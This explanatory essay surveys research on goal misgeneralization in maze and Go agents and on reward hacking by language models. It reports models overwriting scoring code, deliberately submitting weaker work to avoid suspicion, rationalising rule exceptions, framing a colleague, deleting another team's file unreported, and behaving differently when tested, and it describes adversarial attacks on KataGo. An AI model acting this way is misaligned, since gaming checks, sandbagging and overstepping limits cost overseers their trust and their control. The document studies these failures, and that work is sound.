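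They tried this in a small grid world. An agent that reliably walked to its goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was only 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a single route and moved at random after the researchers changed its starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, and it requires the observer to decide in advance which goals are plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour cannot supply assumptions of this kind.

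The CoinRun agent's skill in unfamiliar levels suggests that it has a goal, but a rule such as "go right, and jump over whatever is in the way" could produce much of the same behaviour. A better test would be to block the direct route so that the agent had to go left first. Knowing the reward helps the researchers rule out goals for this agent more than it helps them identify one.

Two of their other experiments show that a known reward may not determine the goal. In one, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training reward did not distinguish colour from shape, so only the designers' intentions could determine which choice was correct.

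In the other experiment, an agent collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so another key was always useful. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the human taste for sugar, since the agent kept pursuing something that had once helped it get reward, even when more of it no longer helped.

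The same agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in the corner of the screen, which are pictures of the keys already in its inventory. Hoarding real keys looks like a learned objective that differs from the reward, whereas chasing the pictures looks like a detector error made while pursuing that objective. One agent can therefore show both, and we could not tell them apart by looking at the reward alone.

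More varied training greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels made the agent far more likely to pursue it. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, by contrast, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region where its target could appear was quite large.

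These experiments support the first premise of the argument from human tastes, because the training was consistent with several objectives and the agents often acquired an unintended one. They hardly test the second premise. A CoinRun agent can run and jump but cannot build anything, so it cannot create a superstimulus for itself, as humans did with ice cream.

### Editing the cheese signal

The CoinRun agent's behaviour left it unclear whether the agent had a goal, so other researchers examined the internals of a similar one. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five region in the top right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to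 the corner.

The network's choice was partly predictable. In about 5,000 mazes, Mini and colleagues looked at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Three measures of distance predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese still mattered after they allowed for the number of steps along the path. Cheese behind a wall can be close in a straight line but many steps away, so the network was responding partly to how near the cheese looked.

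The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid out like a map of the maze. Eleven of them were most active at the position of the cheese. To check that the network used this signal, the researchers replaced it with the signal from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the deciding square in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

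Setting just one of the network's 32,768 activations to a high value by hand often made it ignore the real cheese and go to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation. The edit worked less well for places far from the path to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

This edit seems to change P, the network's estimate of where the cheese is, but not V, the value of cheese. Mini and colleagues describe their channels as representing a goal, which is reasonable if it means the network uses them to decide where to go. But the same information about the cheese's location would be just as useful to an agent that wanted to avoid it.

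A second kind of edit tested what happens when the cheese signal gets stronger. The researchers recorded the network's activations for a maze with cheese, subtracted those for the same maze without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the running network's activations substantially reduced cheese-seeking, often with the same effect as hiding the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

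Doubling the signal did not make the network pursue the cheese more strongly, as an internal superstimulus would have. This suggests that the response was already at its limit or that the network used the signal only to locate the cheese. A vector for the top right corner also worked in only one direction, drawing the network towards the corner when added but not keeping it away when subtracted. These results come from one small network and may not apply to others, but they show that exaggerating what an agent detects does not always make the agent pursue it more strongly.

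### Go programs that misjudge the board

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time of the following tests, was trained to win by playing against itself. It looks ahead through possible moves, uses a neural network to estimate the chance of winning from the resulting positions, and prefers moves that lead to high estimates. Turner's 2022 argument does not cover agents like KataGo, which search for the option that they themselves rate highest.

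Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries to beat the Go program KataGo. Each adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When KataGo played without search, the first adversary tricked it into ending the game early while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers blocked this trick, a second adversary learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring.

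This second adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that searched 4,096 steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched 10 million steps per move, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet the adversary lost to human amateurs, so it was exploiting a weakness in KataGo rather than playing well.

KataGo built the ring while wrongly expecting to win, which suggests that it had not acquired a preference for rings over victory. For most of a game it went on to lose, it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. A preference for rings would not explain this error, because a program with that preference could forecast its defeat accurately and keep building.

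Other results support this explanation. With more search, KataGo evaluated the decisive positions more accurately and lost less often, as we would expect if its losses came from misjudging those positions. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activity on two boards that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring on one of them. A few channels in one layer responded very differently to the two boards, and later training against the attack changed the same channels.

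Knowing KataGo's design helps here as much as knowing its reward. Its search selects moves by their estimated chance of winning, so the value of a win is fixed and any error in the ratings is an error in P. The CoinRun agent has no such structure, so its designers could know its reward equally well and still have to guess what it was pursuing. KataGo mistakenly rated the ring positions as nearly certain wins, but it gave similar ratings to positions it really was winning, so the ring positions are not clearly superstimuli.

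### Attempts to repair the mistake

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after further training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 search steps with a slightly different version of the attack.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. The first was the developers' continued training on ring positions. The second alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table gives the results against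 newly trained adversaries.

| Defence | Type of attack | Defender's search steps per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, adversary from the final round | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | Ring | 512 | 81% |
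| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. For example, the separately trained adversary in the fourth row won only 4 per cent of games when the defender searched 4,096 steps. But every defended program remained vulnerable to some version of the ring attack, including versions with differences a human player would find trivial. The programs had learned to handle particular rings without learning that rings in general can be captured. Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots.

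The contrast with CoinRun, where a few randomly placed coins corrected the agent's behaviour across many levels, does not show that wrong goals are easier to retrain than wrong judgements, because the tests were not equally demanding. Tseng and colleagues trained adversaries to find whatever errors remained, while the CoinRun researchers tested randomly generated levels. Someone who searched for the worst possible CoinRun level might find that the retrained agent still ran past some coins.

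The Go results also weaken one part of Turner's reply. KataGo chose moves that led to positions it misjudged, even with an enormous amount of search and although it was not looking for such positions. But an opponent had to create the opportunity for these mistakes, so the results don't show how often a planning agent would make such mistakes without an opponent like that.

### Rewarding an arbitrary symbol

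Language models bring knowledge and associations to their training that a maze agent or Go program lacks. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, tried to separate the effect of reward from these associations by using mazes whose tiles were emojis of everyday office items with no obvious good or bad meaning. Stepping on a triangular ruler gave a reward, stepping on a card index gave a penalty, and the receipts that made up the path carried a very small penalty. According to Williams, the model saw only a text listing its position and the four neighbouring tiles, and replied with a direction.

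After reinforcement learning, the researchers averaged the model's internal activations at the ends of routes that finished on a ruler, then subtracted the average for other routes to get a reward vector. The same calculation for the card index gave a punishment vector, which pointed in nearly the opposite direction.

Outside the maze, steering the model towards the punishment end of the scale made it refuse more requests, describe itself more negatively, report less confidence in its answers and repeatedly abandon correct reasoning. Steering it towards the reward end had the opposite effects. On unrelated mathematics and knowledge questions, activity along the scale tended to be higher when the model's answer was right. Swapping which emoji brought the reward produced the same results, so the particular emoji were not responsible.

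The vectors also had these effects in models that had never been trained on the maze, including some that had only learned to predict text. Han and colleagues conclude that training linked the maze to a scale the model already had, which they describe as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used a different method and found a similar direction in another model of the same family. This direction separated correct code from corrupted code, and steering the model towards its high end suppressed self-correction.

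This complicates both sides of the dispute. The argument from human tastes assumes that training could produce almost any want, but here training attached an arbitrary reward to something general that the model had learned from text. That might make the effects of training easier to predict, but it could also spread them further than the designers intended, since a reward for rulers in a maze involved a scale that affects refusals elsewhere.

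The result does not show that the model came to want reward. Most of the effects remained when Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. The scale may therefore track whether a move is right, however the model was trained. Doing well at something is also different from valuing it. A chess player can know that a game is going well without caring much about it, and Williams points out that people often feel anxious just as they get close to what they want.

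Han and colleagues' scale is more like P than V, if their description of it is correct. An input optimised to push the model as high as possible on this scale would be a superstimulus for the model's estimate of its own success. Judging by the steering results, such an input would probably make the model too confident to check its work. This would reveal a fault in the model's self-assessment but would not show what it was trying to achieve.

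For the scale to guide choices, the model would also need to use it to compare the available options. Williams notes that Han and colleagues did not report separate values for the different moves, and that they measured the scale when the model was about to step on the final tile. The effect on abandoned reasoning suggests that the scale may influence the simpler choice of whether to continue or try something else. The maze could not test this because each tile became a penalty tile once the model had stepped on it, so going back was never worthwhile.

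The study also did not establish whether the trained model seeks rulers for their own sake. An experimenter could tell the model that rulers are now penalized and card indexes rewarded, check that it could repeat the new rule, and put it back in the maze. A model whose goal is a high score should switch to card indexes. One that kept choosing rulers might have rulers as a goal, or might only have a habit that the new instruction failed to change. Placing the rulers where the model could reach them only by an unfamiliar route would help distinguish these two explanations.

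## Reward hacking by language models

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled to collect bonus points instead of finishing the race. It had no general knowledge of races, so it could not have known that anyone wanted it to finish. A language model that cheats on a programming task can often describe what the user wanted, so its behaviour needs a different explanation.

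### What o3 did with its scoring code

METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, collected many cases of reward hacking by OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write fast code for graphics chips. The scoring program had already computed the correct result, and o3 wrote code that searched the running program for that result and returned it. The code also switched off the synchronisation that the timer relied on, so the code appeared to run in almost no time. On another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

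An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, one of METR's sets of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on another set, RE-Bench, which implies a rate of about 30 per cent, and on one RE-Bench task o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that being able to read the whole scoring function made cheating easier and made o3 more likely to think of it, though the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

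METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics task adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its hack was what the user wanted.

Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. METR tested different instructions on one task, with 20 runs for each. o3 still planned a hack in most runs when told to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. It also planned one in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences, although METR expected o3 to notice that this scenario was contrived. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for a high score, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. People could also cheat in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late, and on rare occasions they did.

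### Why this differs from an animal's mistake

o3 could already state that the user did not want its hack, and an instruction that repeated the point changed little. Its estimate of what the user wanted was right, but seems to have had too little influence on its choice. In this respect, o3 is more like a person who enjoys sucralose while knowing that it isn't sugar than a gull chick fooled by the rod or a wasp fooled by an orchid, which should lose interest once it learns the truth.

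o3 answered "no" to a direct question after it had written the plan, so the answer is weaker evidence than it looks. A model may be able to judge a plan when asked but not use that judgement while planning. The failed instructions are better evidence because they stated the user's wish before o3 began.

Some hacks do involve a mistake about the world. On one task, o3 often assumed that it had access to the answers to a set of programming problems and wrote code to read them, but there were no answers to find. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have taught o3 to look for answers.

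A model trained to follow a rule can also generate arguments that the rule does not apply. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule against helping with serious harm. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Its reasoning included an argument that its rules did not apply, for instance because a weapon was small, before 92 per cent of its harmful answers. The figure was 34 per cent for a model given the reinforcement learning but not the constitution training.

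The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports similar behaviour in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions it treated as acceptable. A model that has justified an exception may now hold a false belief, but the inclination to act probably came first and produced that belief, whereas a fooled chick pecks because it already holds a false belief.

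### Four explanations for a hack

A model that edits a test file may be seeking the reward that training gave for passing tests, a passing score on the current task, or the user's approval. Or the edit may serve no goal and just be a habit that training reinforced. These explanations predict the same behaviour during training, and their predictions differ only when circumstances change.

| What the model is after | Observation that would favour this explanation |
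|---|---|
| Reward | It cheats when it believes that training will use its score, and stops when it believes otherwise |
| A passing score | It cheats whatever it believes about training, and finds a new method when the checks change |
| The user's approval | It stops when the user objects, or cheats only where the user will not notice |
| Nothing beyond a habit | It repeats the same trick after the trick has stopped raising its score |

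METR's results are evidence against the view that o3 mainly wanted the user's approval. If o3 had wanted to please the user honestly, it should have obeyed the instruction not to cheat, and if it had wanted only to look honest, it should have hidden its hacks, but it described them openly in its output. The results do not show which of the other explanations is correct. METR's tests gave o3 no reward, but o3 might have believed that it was earning some by cheating.

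*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that got hold of a task's answers without permission. The model then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A habit of getting the highest possible score would not lead a model to do this. The model seems to have considered how someone would judge the result.

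### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested more systematically whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that described what the grader rewards. This method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, tends to make a model act as if the documents were true. They chose it over stating the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might have recognised such a prompt as a test.

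In early trials, models that learned what one authority preferred sometimes inferred that others preferred it too. A model could therefore adopt the grader's preferred coding style to please users. To prevent this, the researchers always gave the grader and a second authority opposite preferences. In one experiment, one copy of a model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task.

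The test used two versions of o3, saved early and late in a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to move, so Højmark and colleagues measured most of their gaps in log-odds:

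Δ = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is the rate of a behaviour when the model believes the grader favours that behaviour, and p₂ is the rate when the model believes the grader opposes it. For the promises, Δ is about 0.7 in the early version and 4.2 in the late one. General obedience to authority cannot explain this, because the late version still kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the task finished at any cost (last column).

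The late version also followed the grader more on choices as trivial as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly favored the grader during training, whether the grader's preferences conflicted with those of the leadership, those of users or European Union law. How the model weighed those other authorities against each other changed much less.

Højmark and colleagues also tested whether learning to hack produces only a narrow habit. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks, where it learned to pass by editing the test files. One of the style tests involved two ways of building a list in Python. The model's use of the grader's preferred way varied by 33 percentage points depending on its beliefs about the grader before the hacking training, and by 86 points afterwards. A habit of editing test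 files would not explain this increase, so the model had evidently learned something more general. In Kimi K2.5, another model that had learned to hack, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

The experiment resembles a correction test run in both directions. The researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader, and in the late version of o3 its behaviour changed too. The grader's verdict therefore mattered to what the model did. But the model might have wanted the verdict for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights, and Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. The design also does not distinguish wanting reward from wanting a passing score. The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the documents may have changed more in the model than the beliefs they described.

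### Reasoning about graders

The written reasoning of these models seems to offer a more direct view of their aims. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, found that o3 reasoned increasingly about rewards and monitoring during the same stage of training, including some that its tasks never mentioned. On alignment tests, the share of runs in which it remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. It also searched more often for a grading script. The increase appeared even where the length of its reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning did not explain it.

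It is hard to infer a motive from this reasoning. In one test, o3 was asked to report its own answers to a safety board. As training went on, it considered more possible forms of oversight, but it took misaligned actions about as often at the end as at the start. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that made several levels of guesses about what its testers would want it to think, which "permits nearly any interpretation".

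Evidence from inside a model is easier to interpret. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to hack. When Anthropic steered the model against its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it received less reward in training. So that representation was helping to produce the rewarded behaviour, whether or not the model wrote about it.

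### The case for habit

The forum post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that the behavior users see in everyday work is mostly habit, and distinguishes these "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". One example is a Claude Opus model that overstates the success of its work. The model readily agrees that the user dislikes this, but almost nothing gets it to stop. A model trying to satisfy the user, or even to fool a careless judge into thinking the user was satisfied, would change its approach.

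This is an informal correction test, and Opus had evidently taken in the correction, since it could state it accurately. However, the evidence is only one user's experience. A researcher who had worked on both OpenAI studies replied that the studies showed models adapting to what they think the grader wants. The post's author agreed that models do this but held that it depends on the setting. The two positions are compatible, because a model could pursue a score flexibly on tasks that resemble its training and show only leftover habits elsewhere.

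### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

Learning to reward hack can change how a model behaves in other ways, which suggests that hacking is more than an isolated habit. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of harmless cheating on simple tasks and found that the models went on to misbehave in other ways. According to Khursheed and colleagues, each prompt states how the answer will be scored, and the scoring method is easy to exploit. For example, a thank-you note might score points for words such as "grateful", so a model can do well by repeating them. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when narrow training leads to broad misconduct like this.

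Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues, used reinforcement learning instead of examples. The models practised in coding environments from Anthropic's own training, where weaknesses let them pass without solving the problem. The models learned about these weaknesses from prompt hints or synthetic documents. Jose and Stastny report in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) that the models that learned to hack also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

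*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked in Anthropic's study: preventing the hacking, varied safety training and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but it mostly doesn't develop the wider misalignment. Jose and Stastny describe inoculation prompting as the most reliable of the three.

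Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, using a prompt that included hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. They then averaged ten measures of misalignment. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and can expand its own role by falsely accusing a colleague of breaking the law. Models that had learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across runs. In other runs, the prompt included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Those models also hacked, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to.

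### Why the same hack can have different effects

The update rule behind Turner's argument may explain how one sentence could matter so much. Writing a program that ends before its tests run is the same action and earns the same reward under either prompt. But the rule makes an action more likely in a particular situation, which includes the prompt, so the weights can change differently. If the prompt doesn't permit the hack, the quickest way to make it more likely may be to strengthen a general disregard for what the developers want. The update need not strengthen that disregard when the prompt permits the hack, because the model can then hack by doing what the prompt allows.

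Jose and Stastny think that models already associate cheating with other misconduct because of their training text. They tried to break this association in advance by training Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to describe hacking favorably and defended it in debates. Yet after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, all higher than those of the models not trained on the documents. Its stated approval of hacking was therefore a poor predictor of how learning to hack would affect it. The documents may have strengthened the association they were meant to remove.

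A similar set of documents did shape later behaviour when it created an association that Llama lacked. These documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After training on both the documents and reward hacking, Llama cited consequences considerably more often to justify its ethical judgements. Neither kind of training had much effect alone.

The effect also varies between models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models from two families. The models hacked consistently, but their misalignment was inconsistent. After learning about the hacks from documents, two runs of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed the colleague in 65 and 39 per cent of trials, while the 32-billion-parameter model did so in 25 and 15 per cent. Rates on the other tests were mostly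 far lower. Misalignment increased little in gpt-oss-120b, which learned to hack from hints in the prompt. Average misalignment was highest when the prompt asked the model to hack, contrary to Anthropic's result, but Golechha and colleagues say the low rates and wide margins of error make this hard to interpret.

In some of the Olmo runs, the hacking looked habitual. The larger model sometimes worked on a real solution in its reasoning and then submitted a hack it had not mentioned. This was more common when a stronger penalty kept the model close to its starting behaviour. Golechha and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised the hack in such runs, which might explain why it showed less misalignment elsewhere.

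Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no misaligned personality in o3 at the end of the stage they studied, and no misconduct on two of the tests from Anthropic's study. Successful hacking had been rare in that stage, so the results of the two studies are not directly comparable. But the o3 results show that a model can reason at length about its grader without becoming malicious in general.

How far a hack spreads can depend on what a model learned beforehand. Models trained on Khursheed and colleagues' constitution, which also included a rule against gaming evaluations, still learned to hack coding tasks when rewarded for it. But they continued to cheat less than the ordinary gpt-oss-20b on the written exercises from *School of Reward Hacks*. If they had learned a general objective of getting high scores, they should have cheated readily on these exercises too, since the prompts explained how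 the scoring worked.

Nobody could tell these models apart from their cheating code alone. Two of them might use the same code to end a program before its tests run, and only a test in another setting would show that one would also frame a colleague. A hack shows that a model has a way to pass without doing the work. Researchers have to infer the model's objective from what it does when the hack becomes useless, when the user forbids it, or when the task offers nothing to hack.

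### Cheating rates in late 2026

Current models vary widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives a rate of 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and notes that the seven lowest rates were all for models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

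In these rates, Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and did not report the deletion. The agent might have been aiming to finish the task regardless of the harm, or it might not have checked whether anyone needed the file. Two models with the same rate could therefore have quite different aims.

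Measured rates can also be too low because some cheating goes unnoticed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used another language model to look for cheating in its tests and treats the results as lower bounds, since that model may miss cases.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour rises when researchers suppress a model's awareness of being tested and falls when they induce it. A low cheating rate could therefore mean that a model behaves well, or that it recognised the test. Højmark and colleagues found that one model, asked to choose between a user's preference and a grader's, chose the user's because it predicted that graders would reward this, so a simple test would have recorded it as loyal to the user.

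A model that suspects it is being tested might also cheat more. METR points out that a model may treat finding a loophole as part of a test's challenge, particularly in cybersecurity, and might not do the same in real work.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared o3 at the end of its ability-focused training with the released version, which had also had safety training. In one test, which gave o3 a strong incentive to falsify safety records, its rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent, and the share of runs in which it reasoned about graders and oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether o3 had stopped thinking about its graders or had only stopped writing such thoughts down.
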